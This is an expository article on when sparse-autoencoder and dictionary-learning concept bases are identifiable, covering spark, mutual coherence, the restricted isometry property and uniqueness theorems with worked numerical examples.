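# Identifiability of learned dictionaries: when a concept basis can be recovered, and how that is used to judge disentanglement

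## What it means for a concept basis to be recoverable

A language model turns text into vectors, called activations, at every layer. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, would like to write each activation as a sum of meaningful parts. A learned dictionary is one way to do this. It approximates each activation x as x ≈ Dz, where the columns of the matrix D, called atoms, are directions in activation space, and the vector z, called the code, holds their coefficients. Researchers then label an atom with a concept, such as "tennis" or "legal language", by looking at the inputs that make its coefficient large.

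A dictionary is identifiable when all solutions that fit the data equally well agree, apart from harmless differences such as the order of the atoms. Otherwise, two quite different dictionaries can describe the activations equally well, and the labels on either depend on which one training happened to produce. The problem is much older than neural networks. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) start their review, *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, from factor analysis, a statistical method that explains many measurements by a few hidden variables. Statisticians have known about its ambiguity since the 1950s or earlier.

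### Concepts, directions and superposition

The linear representation hypothesis is that activations are sums of concept directions, or atoms. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) illustrate it in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* with the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". A good representation of this text should show that it concerns tennis, that it mentions two particular players, that the event took place in England and that the victory was decisive. Each of these properties has an atom. The headline's code, which lists the coefficient of each atom, has a handful of non-zero entries, and zeros for cats, algebraic geometry and nearly everything else. A code with at most k non-zero coefficients is k-sparse.

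Activations typically have thousands of dimensions, but there are many more concepts than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent the extra concepts with nearly perpendicular directions, which causes some interference between them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, examined this in very small networks that had to compress input variables into a smaller number of neurons and then reconstruct them. When the inputs were dense, the network represented the two most important variables with perpendicular directions and dropped the others. As the inputs became sparser, it represented more variables than it had neurons. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes this result in terms of the overlaps between directions, which are close to zero at low compression and substantial at high compression.

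A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions is overcomplete, and it has no inverse because infinitely many codes produce the same activation. Compressed sensing, a branch of applied mathematics, shows that a sparse code can still be recovered if the dictionary D is known and no small group of atoms can replace another. D is unknown in a trained network, so *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) turns to sparse coding, which alternates between estimating the codes for the current dictionary and updating the dictionary for the current codes. According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), safety researchers got from the superposition hypothesis to the sparse autoencoder by borrowing these tools.

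### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns the dictionary and a fast way of computing codes at the same time. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give its standard form. The encoder computes z = σ(Wx + b), where W is a matrix, b a vector, and σ a function that sets many entries to zero. The decoder computes the reconstruction x̂ = Dz + c, with c another vector. Training adjusts all of these to minimise, on average over the activations,

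‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z).

The squared distance measures the reconstruction error. S(z) is a sparsity penalty, often the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and λ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, needs no penalty because its encoder keeps only the k largest coefficients. A feature is an atom together with its coefficient.

Halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every atom leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty, which is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Practitioners prevent this by fixing the length of the atoms, usually at one, so the scale of a feature is set by convention.

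### The rotation problem

Reconstruction alone cannot single out a dictionary. For any invertible matrix R,

x = Dz = (DR)(R⁻¹z),

so the dictionary DR with the codes R⁻¹z reproduces every activation exactly as well as D with z. Recovery of D depends on whether anything else in the model rules R out.

Sometimes the data cannot determine the concept basis. Suppose that two factors (variables that truly generated the data) are independent standard Gaussians, and let D be the identity, so that x = z. A scatter plot of the data is a round cloud, which looks the same when the axes are rotated by 45 degrees. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that if x = Uz for a rotation U, the density of x is proportional to exp(−½‖Uᵀx‖²), which equals exp(−½‖x‖²) because rotation preserves length. The density does not depend on U, so no amount of data can identify U. Counting parameters also shows that D cannot be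 recovered, since D has four entries but a centred Gaussian in two dimensions is determined by only three numbers, two variances and a covariance.

If the dictionary stays the same but only one factor is active at a time, the data lie on two lines, the horizontal and vertical axes. The activation (3, 0) then has the code (3, 0) in the original dictionary, with one non-zero coefficient. In the rotated dictionary, with atoms at 45 and 135 degrees, its code is about (2.12, −2.12). Both codes reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the rotated one has two non-zero coefficients, and the sum of their absolute values is 4.24 instead of 3. This sum increases by the same 41% at every other non-zero point on the two lines. The only rotations that don't increase it are multiples of 90 degrees, which swap the axes or flip their signs, so sparsity determines the dictionary up to the order and sign of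 its atoms.

Other properties can also break the symmetry. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the factors are independent and not Gaussian. For example, two independent factors with uniform distributions fill a square, and turning it by 45 degrees produces a diamond, so the rotation is detectable. Basic ICA, however, assumes as many factors as observed variables. In superposition there are more factors than variables, so work on SAEs relies mostly on sparsity.

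Sparsity can also favour the wrong dictionary. If the two factors are always active together and at equal strength, every activation lies on the diagonal, where a single diagonal atom needs one coefficient and the true dictionary needs two. Peng and colleagues compare this to a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word is enough until the person has to describe a tree standing alone, which takes "sidewalktree" and another word for the missing sidewalk. Separate words become worthwhile when trees also appear alone, so the uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues requires data that cover every combination of k concepts.

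### Equivalence classes

In the strict sense, a model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of data. Hardly any useful model meets this standard. Hyvärinen and colleagues give the example of a simulated coin, in which a program draws a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same coin as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4. Only the ratio is identifiable. Researchers therefore speak of identifiability up to an equivalence class, meaning that they agree to ignore certain differences between parameter values.

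What a model holds fixed determines the class of transformations up to which a concept basis can be recovered. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) contrasts factor analysis with ICA. Factor analysis fixes the factors as standard Gaussians, which rules out rescaling but still allows rotation. ICA assumes the factors are non-Gaussian, which rules out rotation, but otherwise leaves their distribution open, so rescaling remains possible.

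*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) adapts the definition to learned representations. An unknown map g produces the data from the true factors z, and an encoder f computes a code from the data. The encoder identifies the factors up to a class G if f(g(z)) = h(z) for some h in G. In other words, generating data from the factors and then encoding it returns the factors, changed only in ways that G permits. The paper's running example is an electrical circuit with four factors: ambient temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V.

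| Equivalence class | Permitted change | A code for the circuit | What a single feature reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation and scaling | Reorder the factors and multiply each by a non-zero constant | (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V) | The value of one factor, up to sign and unit |
| Elementwise nonlinear | Reorder the factors and apply a smooth invertible function to each | (tanh T, R³, ∛I, sinh V) | The ranking of one factor's values, possibly reversed |
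| Affine | Multiply by any invertible matrix and add a constant | A(T, R, I, V) | A mixture of factors, with no meaning of its own |

Suppose that the second feature doubles. If the features are recovered up to permutation and scaling, the resistance has doubled. If they are recovered up to an elementwise nonlinear change, a change in resistance alone caused the doubling, but its size is unknown. If they are recovered only up to an affine change, any of the four quantities could be the cause. The affine code still loses no information, because a linear regression from all its entries to a known factor (a linear probe) recovers that factor exactly. An affine ambiguity therefore preserves claims about the code as a whole, but not claims such as "this feature represents resistance". Disentanglement requires each feature to depend on only one factor, so it needs one of the two stricter classes.

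*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) shows that the same network can meet one standard of recovery and fail another. Zhou and Klindt trained networks to classify synthetic data, with as many neurons in the final representation as there were factors. Some networks had a linear output and others a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. Some data came from factors spread over a sphere and other data from sparse, non-negative factors. Over ten random seeds, every combination recovered the factors almost perfectly up to a linear map. When Zhou and Klindt allowed only reordering and rescaling, only the ReLU networks trained on sparse, non-negative factors succeeded, and they converged slowly. In most of the networks, a single neuron still represented a blend of factors.

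All three classes assume that there are as many features as factors, but an SAE usually has more features than factors. Joshi and colleagues extend the definition to require only that some subset of the features recovers some subset of the factors. This requirement is much weaker because it ignores the remaining features, which may correspond to nothing.

### Uniqueness, search, data and meaning

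Whether an SAE has "found the concepts" of a network involves four separate questions, and a good answer to one does not settle the others.

Identifiability theorems address only whether the solution is unique. Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that identifiability is a property of the model, not of any estimation method. The theorems compare exact distributions or perfect solutions, which no training run attains.

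An algorithm can fail to recover a dictionary even when the data contain enough information to do so. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated 768-dimensional activations from known dictionaries, with about 60 atoms active in each activation. When all atoms were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered a dictionary of 3,072 atoms almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 between learned and true atoms, but at 9,216 atoms the similarity was only 0.23. Their own method, which replaces the single pass through the encoder with a separate optimisation for every activation, came close to perfect recovery in all 16 of their settings, including this one, so the SAE's failure was not due to a lack of information in the data. An SAE can also learn the correct dictionary but produce inaccurate codes. A ReLU SAE that had matched the 3,072 atoms at 0.98 produced codes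 whose correlation with the true ones was 0.83, and optimising the codes afterwards, with the dictionary frozen, raised this to 0.975.

The amount of data that a theorem shows to be sufficient for recovery can be far more than is needed in practice. Song and colleagues adapt a result under which a suitable collection of k·C(n, k)² sparse codes is enough to determine a dictionary of n atoms, where k is the number of atoms active at a time and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. For 16 atoms with three active at a time, that is 940,800 codes. In a synthetic test of this size, they used 50,000 random samples, and a TopK SAE still reached an average similarity of 0.97 with the true atoms.

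Identifiability does not guarantee that a solution is meaningful to people. In a circuit, for example, Ohm's law makes voltage the product of current and resistance, and resistance depends on temperature, so these four factors have only two degrees of freedom. A code that keeps only temperature and current is complete, and so is one that lists all four. Joshi and colleagues observe that the appropriate description depends on the task and cannot be determined from the representation alone. Hyvärinen and colleagues suggest that an identifiable component might serve as a medical biomarker even if nobody can interpret how the network computes it.

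### Repeatable answers and true answers

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two senses of "identifiability". A model is statistically identifiable if any two perfect solutions of its training problem give the same representation. It is structurally identifiable if every perfect solution matches the true hidden factors. Both definitions allow for a permitted change and a small error. The statistical sense comes from mathematical statistics, and the structural sense comes from econometrics, where Koopmans and Reiersøl in 1950 assumed that the true mechanism was among the candidates.

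Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. Suppose a permitted change h turns the code from one training run into the true factors, and h′ does the same for a second run. Applying h′ to the second code and then undoing h gives the first code. Since undoing or combining permitted changes gives another permitted change, the two codes differ only by a permitted change. If each run recovers the true factors with an error of at most δ, the two codes match to within 2Cδ after a permitted change, where C bounds the factor by which a permitted change can stretch distances.

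Different runs can agree without recovering the true concepts. Nelson and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. Under the usual conditions, everyone who does this with enough data gets the same slope, but they recover the straight line nearest to the curve rather than the curve itself. Something similar would happen when learning a dictionary for the two factors that are always active together, since repeated runs would find the diagonal atom instead of the factors.

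There is no list of true factors to compare with for a real language model. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, conclude that nobody can evaluate structural identifiability for such a model. They instead define an SAE as identifiable if two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data agree closely in both their dictionaries and their codes, up to the order and sign of the atoms.

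Comparing dictionaries from different runs is better at exposing failure than at confirming success. Two dictionaries that differ by more than order and scale cannot both be the true one, and Song and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which standard SAEs from different random starts shared as little as 30% of their features. Even this does not prove that the underlying problem lacks a unique solution, because either run may have stopped short of the optimum. In the synthetic experiments of Choi and colleagues, agreement between seeds correlated with recovery of the truth, at 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. But the experimenters had constructed every activation as a sparse sum of atoms. If a language model's activations have some other structure, a dictionary could come out the same on every run without capturing that structure.

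## When a sparse code is unique for a known dictionary

Suppose we know the true dictionary D but not the code of an activation x. If two equally sparse codes fit x, they correspond to two different sets of concepts, and x gives no basis for choosing between them.

### Spark

The spark of D is the smallest number of linearly dependent atoms. Donoho and Elad (2003) coined the term in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* and showed that if spark(D) > 2k, each activation has at most one k-sparse code.

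To prove uniqueness, suppose z and z′ are k-sparse codes of the same activation, so Dz = Dz′ and D(z − z′) = 0. The difference z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. If it were not zero, those entries would be the coefficients of a linear dependence among at most 2k atoms. That is impossible when the spark exceeds 2k, so z = z′.

The condition is also necessary. If some group of 2k or fewer atoms is linearly dependent, a weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, equals zero. Moving half of the terms to the other side gives two different codes for the same vector, each with at most k non-zero entries.

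A code with fewer than spark(D)/2 non-zero entries is the sparsest one possible, so one can verify a candidate by counting its non-zero entries, however it was found. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, call this result elementary but surprising, because finding the sparsest code is a search over combinations of atoms, and in such problems one can usually check only that no small change improves a candidate. According to Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, the same sparsity condition also makes a learned dictionary unique, given enough suitable data.

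The atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2 form a dictionary small enough to check by hand. No two of them are parallel, but the first plus the second equals √2 times the third, so the spark is 3. This exceeds 2 but not 4, so 1-sparse codes are unique and 2-sparse codes need not be. The point (2, 1) has three of them:

| Atoms used | Code | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | (2, 1, 0) | 3 |
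| First and third | (1, 0, √2) | 2.41 |
| Second and third | (0, −1, 2√2) | 3.83 |

A ReLU encoder never produces negative coefficients, which rules out the last code but leaves the other two. The usual sparsity penalty favours (1, 0, √2), whose coefficients have the smallest sum. If the point came from the first two atoms, this code is wrong, and the error can't be detected from the SAE's output.

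### Mutual coherence

Finding the spark of a large dictionary means searching through groups of atoms for the smallest linearly dependent group. The problem is NP-hard, as Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for every dictionary. Mutual coherence, μ, is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two different atoms. It is much easier to compute because it involves only pairs.

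Coherence gives a lower bound on the spark. Take p atoms of length one and write their inner products in a p × p matrix. Every diagonal entry is 1, and the other p − 1 entries in each row are at most μ in size. If (p − 1)μ < 1, the diagonal entry outweighs the rest of its row. A matrix with this property is invertible, so the p atoms are independent. It follows that spark(D) ≥ 1 + 1/μ, and that k-sparse codes are unique whenever

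k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

In the three-atom dictionary, μ is 0.707, which makes the right-hand side 1.21 and guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1, the same limit the spark gives. Wang and colleagues give a looser condition, μ(k − 1) < 1. This makes any k atoms independent, but two k-sparse codes can together use 2k atoms, so it does not guarantee uniqueness. The three-atom dictionary meets the looser condition at k = 2, yet the point (2, 1) has three 2-sparse codes.

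Low coherence also makes the sparsest code easy to find. Exhaustive search for it is intractable, as Donoho and Tanner (2006) point out in *Thresholds for the Recovery of Sparse Solutions via L1 Minimization*. But Bruckstein and colleagues prove that two fast methods find it exactly whenever k is below the coherence limit. Orthogonal matching pursuit adds one atom at a time, choosing the one that most reduces the remaining error, and refits the coefficients each time. Basis pursuit chooses the code with the smallest sum of absolute coefficient values among all codes that reproduce the activation.

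If a TopK SAE's encoder weights were the dictionary atoms, the encoder would simply take the inner product of the activation with every atom and keep the k largest. Under the classical condition given in *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Schnass, 2014), this thresholding selects the right atoms when the ratio of the smallest active coefficient to the largest exceeds roughly 2kμ. The encoder can therefore miss a weakly active concept because of interference from stronger ones, even when the sparse code is unique. Trained encoders learn their own weights and may do better.

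### What noise changes

An SAE does not reconstruct activations exactly, so a useful guarantee has to tolerate some error. Spark cannot provide one because it does not measure how close a group of atoms is to being dependent. For example, two atoms of length one at an angle of 2 degrees are independent, so every exact code is unique. But the point halfway between their tips is only 0.017 from each, so the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct it equally well, with an error of less than 2% of its length.

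Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, use coherence to limit the damage. Let z be the true k-sparse code, let x differ from Dz by a vector of length at most η, and let ẑ be the sparsest code that reproduces x to within η. If k is below the coherence limit, then

‖ẑ − z‖² ≤ 4η² / (1 − μ(2k − 1)).

Since ẑ has no more non-zero entries than z, the difference w = ẑ − z has at most 2k non-zero entries. Both codes reproduce x to within η, so Dw has length at most 2η. The argument about rows and diagonals, applied to 2k atoms, shows that ‖Dw‖² is at least (1 − μ(2k − 1))‖w‖². Combining these two inequalities gives the bound. For the two atoms at 2 degrees, the bound on the code's error is 81 times the noise. With noise of about 0.017, this is about 1.41, the distance between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

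With noise, the fast methods need stronger assumptions. When basis pursuit is relaxed to allow an error, a similar bound holds only for k < (1 + 1/μ)/4, half the earlier limit. Orthogonal matching pursuit needs the smallest active coefficient to be large compared with the noise, but it then also selects the correct atoms.

A code can be numerically close to the true one and still contain a few spurious atoms. Donoho and colleagues observe that scientists routinely fit sparse models to noisy data and treat whatever terms appear as dependable. They prove that if the true code is sufficiently sparse and one deliberately overstates the noise level, basis pursuit selects only atoms that belong to the true code, although it may miss some.

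### The restricted isometry property

Coherence is a pessimistic measure because it treats every pair of atoms as if it overlapped as much as the worst pair, and as if all the overlaps added up. The restricted isometry property (RIP) applies to whole groups of atoms instead. D has the property for s-sparse codes, with constant δ, if every such code z satisfies

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

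The difference between any two k-sparse codes has at most 2k non-zero entries, so s = 2k covers it. If δ is below 1, D cannot map a non-zero difference to zero, so k-sparse codes are unique. With noise, the same inequality limits the error of the sparsest code to 2η/√(1 − δ). Bruckstein and colleagues, who define the property without the squares, report a theorem by Candès and Tao that basis pursuit is also exact without noise and stable with it when the constant for 2k-sparse codes is 0.41. At that constant, the error of the sparsest code is at most 2.6 times the noise.

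Checking the property directly is infeasible for a large dictionary. With 4,096 atoms and k = 40, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ groups of 80 atoms to check. Testing a sample of these groups can only disprove the property, by finding one that violates it.

Mathematicians therefore usually prove RIP for random dictionaries. They bound the probability that a single group fails, then sum the bounds over all groups. Hillar and Sommer quote the resulting rule for accurate recovery, d ≥ Ck log(n/k), where d is the number of dimensions, n the number of atoms and C a constant. For 4,096 atoms and k = 40, 768 dimensions are enough only if C is at most about 4.1. At this size, the standard sum exceeds 1 even for the weakest stability guarantee, so the usual proof guarantees nothing. The proof also wouldn't cover an SAE's dictionary, which is trained rather than drawn at random.

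### A dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions

Any 769 vectors in 768 dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark of this dictionary is at most 769. A generic dictionary reaches that maximum. For example, if the entries are independent Gaussian numbers, any 768 atoms are linearly independent with probability one. Codes with up to 384 active atoms are then unique, because 2 × 384 = 768 is less than 769.

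This is a weak property in practice. Three atoms in a common plane would reduce the spark to 3, but an arbitrarily small random change to all the atoms would restore it to 769. The change makes the codes unique but not noticeably easier to tell apart. At k = 384, two codes can together involve 768 atoms, and even a typical group of that size in a random dictionary maps some coefficient vector to a vector about a thousandth as long.

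Coherence can be computed exactly, since there are only 8,386,560 pairs. It also has a floor, the Welch bound, because 4,096 directions cannot all stay nearly perpendicular in 768 dimensions:

μ ≥ √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))) = √(3,328/(768 × 4,095)) ≈ 0.0325.

When μ is at its floor, (1 + 1/μ)/2 is 15.87, so the guarantee holds up to k = 15. A dictionary reaches this floor only if all pairs of atoms overlap equally. In a random dictionary of this size, the largest of the 8.4 million overlaps is typically about 0.19, which lowers the limit to k = 3. A single pair of atoms with a cosine similarity of one third or more lowers it to k = 1.

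| Property of the dictionary | Largest k | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Spark of 769 | 384 | A unique code, if there is no noise |
| Coherence of 0.0325, the lowest possible | 15 | A unique code, and a bounded error for the sparsest code under noise |
| Coherence of 0.0325, with basis pursuit under noise | 7 | A bounded error for a code that is practical to compute |
| Coherence of 0.19, typical of random atoms | 3 | The same as in the second row |

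SAE experiments typically use far more active atoms than the coherence guarantee covers. At k = 40, exact uniqueness still holds by a wide margin, but the coherence guarantee would require μ below 1/79, or 0.0127, which no dictionary of this shape can have. The synthetic activations of Choi and colleagues had about 60 active atoms in 768 dimensions. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms and k = 80 on the language model Gemma-2-2B. Its activations have 2,304 dimensions, which lowers the Welch bound to 0.0138, but the guarantee still holds only up to k = 36.

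The guarantee also weakens as k approaches the largest value it covers. For the best possible dictionary with 768 dimensions, the bound allows an error in the code of up to 3.2 times the noise at k = 10 and 8.4 times at k = 15. If the reconstruction error were 30% of the length of the code, the bound at k = 10 would allow an error almost as long as the code.

Almost any dictionary therefore has exact uniqueness for almost any k that an SAE would use, but stability is guaranteed only for much smaller k. Between k = 15 and k = 384, the codes may or may not be stable, and coherence can't be used to tell which.

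### Random supports

All of these guarantees hold for every k-sparse code, including the worst case, which does occur in some dictionaries. For example, a dictionary of 1,024 single spikes and 1,024 sinusoids, for signals of length 1,024, has coherence 1/32. A comb of 32 evenly spaced spikes is also a sum of 32 sinusoids, so this signal has two equally sparse codes. But few sets of 32 atoms have such a regular pattern. Bruckstein and colleagues report that, for dictionaries of spikes and sinusoids in d dimensions, basis pursuit typically finds the sparsest code when it has up to about d/4 active atoms, which is 256 here.

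Average-case results cover most codes rather than all of them, usually by choosing the support, the set of active atoms, at random. Bruckstein and colleagues tested this on a random dictionary of 200 atoms in 100 dimensions. Its spark of 101 made codes unique up to k = 50, but its coherence of 0.424 guaranteed recovery only for k = 1. They drew 100 random codes at each level of sparsity, and both orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit recovered the true code for every k up to 26. When they added noise with a tenth of the signal's norm, both methods still did very well up to about k = 15.

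In large random dictionaries whose atoms greatly outnumber their dimensions, basis pursuit almost always succeeds if k is below about d/(2 log(n/d)) and almost always fails above it. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the formula gives about 230. This estimate is rough and somewhat optimistic because there are only about five atoms per dimension, but it is far above 40. For dictionaries in general, Schnass cites results in which the sparsity that permits recovery in the average case grows like 1/μ² instead of 1/μ.

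The reason is that the atoms in a typical group are much closer to orthogonal than those in the worst group. In a random dictionary with 768 dimensions, the length of any linear combination of 80 randomly chosen atoms differs from the length of its coefficient vector by at most about a third. If the atoms used by two 40-sparse codes together form such a group, noise cannot easily cause one code to be mistaken for the other.

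Neither kind of randomness is safe to assume for a language model, because training shapes the dictionary and the concepts in a text are not chosen at random. For example, the Wimbledon headline activates tennis, two tennis players and England together. If the atoms for related concepts point in similar directions, the groups of atoms that are active most often may be among the hardest to tell apart. An average over random supports would give these groups almost no weight.

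## When the dictionary itself is unique

In practice, a researcher has only the activations, here called samples, and knows neither the atoms nor the codes. Two dictionaries of n atoms that both reproduce every sample with k-sparse codes must have the same atoms, up to order and scale, if the samples cover every combination of k atoms often enough and a few further conditions hold. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) proved this in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*.

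### From subspaces to atoms

If a dictionary has three linearly independent atoms in three dimensions and each sample uses two of them, then each sample lies in the plane spanned by its two atoms. The samples therefore lie on three planes. Any two of these planes meet in a line along the direction of the atom they share, so finding the planes is enough to find the atoms, apart from their lengths and signs.

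The general proof has to show that no other dictionary can account for the same samples. Suppose there are 16 atoms with three active at a time, which gives C(16, 3) = 560 possible supports. Let the dictionary's spark exceed 6, so that 3-sparse codes are unique. Draw four samples with random coefficients from each support, for a total of 2,240.

Four samples with the same support lie in the three-dimensional subspace spanned by that support's atoms. If their supports are not all the same, the four samples involve at least four atoms, and random coefficients make them linearly independent with probability one. So four samples lie in a three-dimensional subspace only if they share a support.

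Suppose that an alternative dictionary of 16 atoms also reproduces all 2,240 samples with 3-sparse codes. It also has 560 supports. Each spans at most three dimensions, so it can account for at most four samples. Since 560 × 4 = 2,240, each alternative support must account for all four samples from one true support. The two supports then span the same subspace.

The last step is to intersect these subspaces. The subspaces of atoms {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} share only the line spanned by atom 3, because any other shared vector would have two different 3-sparse codes. More generally, two true subspaces meet exactly in the span of the atoms they share. If two alternative supports share two atoms, their subspaces meet in at least two dimensions, so the matching true supports must also share two atoms. This matches pairs of alternative atoms to pairs of true atoms. Repeating the step with pairs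 matches single atoms, and since the dictionaries then agree, the codes do too.

This version of the proof is due to Hillar and Sommer. Aharon and colleagues also needed about (k + 1)·C(n, k) samples, but they required the alternative solution's dictionary to satisfy the spark condition and its codes to cover every support without accidental dependencies. Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, object that ruling out accidental dependencies comes close to assuming uniqueness. Hillar and Sommer require only that the alternative has n atoms and k-sparse codes. This matters in practice because an algorithm cannot easily ensure that the dictionary it is learning satisfies the spark condition.

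### How many samples the proofs need

The count of 2,240 applies to a dictionary fixed before the random draw. Hillar and Sommer also construct a single list of codes that works for every dictionary satisfying the spark condition, which takes k·C(n, k)² = 940,800 samples. The proof for this list uses the pigeonhole principle instead of randomness. Each true support gets 1,680 samples. If an alternative dictionary divides these among its own 560 supports, at least one of them must receive at least three samples. Any three of these samples are linearly independent, so they determine the subspace.

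Song and colleagues quote the larger number for SAEs. If all supports were equally likely, the 50,000 random samples in their synthetic test gave each support an average of 89. About 9,000 samples would be enough to give every support at least four with 95% probability, so their test probably satisfied the sampling condition of the random version.

Neither sample count is attainable at the size of a real SAE. With 4,096 atoms and k = 40, there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ supports, and ten billion activations could cover at most 10¹⁰ of them. The random version needs about 10⁹⁸ samples and the deterministic version about 4 × 10¹⁹⁴.

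Recovery may need far fewer samples, because the pigeonhole argument allows for an alternative dictionary that spreads the samples as evenly as possible over its supports, even if no such dictionary could reproduce them. Counting unknowns gives a rough lower limit. In d dimensions, N samples supply Nd equations, while the unknowns are Nk coefficients and d − 1 numbers for the direction of each of the n atoms. If N is below n(d − 1)/(d − k), there are more unknowns than equations, and other dictionaries close to the true one typically fit equally well. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions with k = 40, this limit is about 4,300, far below 10⁹⁸. Hillar and Sommer leave open how far their bounds can be lowered.

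Hillar and Sommer do describe an experiment in which ordinary data were enough. The experimenters took patches of 16 × 16 pixels at random from a collection of natural images, without trying to cover every support. They compressed the patches to half their size with a random matrix, then learned a dictionary from the compressed patches. The dictionary's atoms looked like noise, but correlating the codes with the original patches gave the edge-like patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images. Hillar and Sommer conclude that visible structure in the atoms should not be the only test of a learned dictionary.

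### Noise, missing supports and surplus atoms

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) show in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that the samples need not cover every support. A smaller set of supports is enough if every atom belongs to the same number of them, r, and the supports containing a given atom have only that atom in common. For example, 16 atoms can be arranged in a circle, with only the 16 runs of three neighbours used as supports. Atom 3 then belongs to {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5}, which share no other atom. With k = 4, the atoms can instead form a 4 × 4 grid, and the four rows and four columns are enough because each atom is the only one shared by its row and column.

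Each support now needs more samples than in the random version, because the alternative dictionary can still use any of its 560 supports. The circle requires 1,121 samples per support, or 17,936 in total. For 4,096 atoms and k = 40, the theorem requires only 4,096 combinations of concepts to occur, instead of all 3 × 10⁹⁶, but it still needs about 5 × 10¹⁰¹ samples. Garfinkle and Hillar report that in simulations with small collections of supports, the pigeonhole step almost always succeeded with a small fraction of the number of samples that guarantees success.

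Using fewer supports also relaxes the condition on the dictionary. In one example, the atoms are the five coordinate directions e₁ to e₅ and a sixth atom v = e₁ + e₃ + e₅. They are arranged in that order on a circle, and only neighbouring pairs can be active. The atoms e₁, e₃, e₅ and v are linearly dependent, so the spark condition fails for k = 2. The dictionary is still recoverable, because no two neighbouring pairs between them contain all four dependent atoms. However, the 2-sparse codes are not unique. The vector v − e₅ uses the neighbouring atoms v and e₅, but it also equals e₁ + e₃.

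For noisy data, suppose the alternative dictionary reproduces each noise-free sample to within ε. If ε is small enough, every matched atom lies within C₁ε of the true atom after reordering and rescaling. The constant C₁ is large when the subspaces meet at narrow angles or when samples that share a support are nearly dependent. The error in the codes is also roughly proportional to ε if the recovered atoms satisfy the spark condition.

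Uniqueness requires some limit on the noise. Suppose that two perpendicular atoms of length one appear only alone, with coefficient 1. A second dictionary could instead contain their midpoint, which is 0.707 from each, and an atom that is never used. If errors of that size are acceptable, the second dictionary fits as well as the original. The theorem rules out this alternative for any ε below 0.707, so its threshold is exact in this example.

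Garfinkle and Hillar also allow for an overestimate of the number of atoms. If the true dictionary has n atoms and the learned one has n′, the theorem guarantees recovery of at least

n − (r − 1)(n′ − n)

true atoms, as long as this number is positive. Each surplus atom can therefore cost r − 1 true ones. For the circle of 16 atoms, r is 3:

| Atoms in the learned dictionary | True atoms that the theorem guarantees |
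|---|---|
| 16 | 16 |
| 17 | 14 |
| 20 | 8 |
| 23 | 2 |
| 24 | 0 |

The theorem does not identify which learned atoms are the true ones, and it places no constraint on the rest. The circular arrangement has r = k, so the tolerance for surplus atoms shrinks as codes become denser. With k = 40 and 4,096 true atoms, the guarantee disappears once there are more than 105 surplus atoms. The grid does better because r is only 2, so a learned dictionary of 20 atoms contains at least 12 of the 16 true ones. Underestimating the number of atoms is easier to detect, because no dictionary with fewer than n atoms can reproduce the samples to within the permitted error.

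In principle, one can check these conditions on a learned dictionary without access to the true one. If the learned atoms and codes satisfy the conditions, every other solution of the same size must match them up to the stated error. But checking the conditions is NP-hard in general. A dictionary that fails the check may still be unique, because Garfinkle and Hillar prove only that their conditions are sufficient.

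### Dictionaries without superposition

Far fewer samples are enough when the atoms are linearly independent, which means there can be no more atoms than dimensions. Cohen and Gillis study this case, which reduces to a complete dictionary, with exactly as many atoms as dimensions. Each sample then has only one code, and k can be as large as n − 1.

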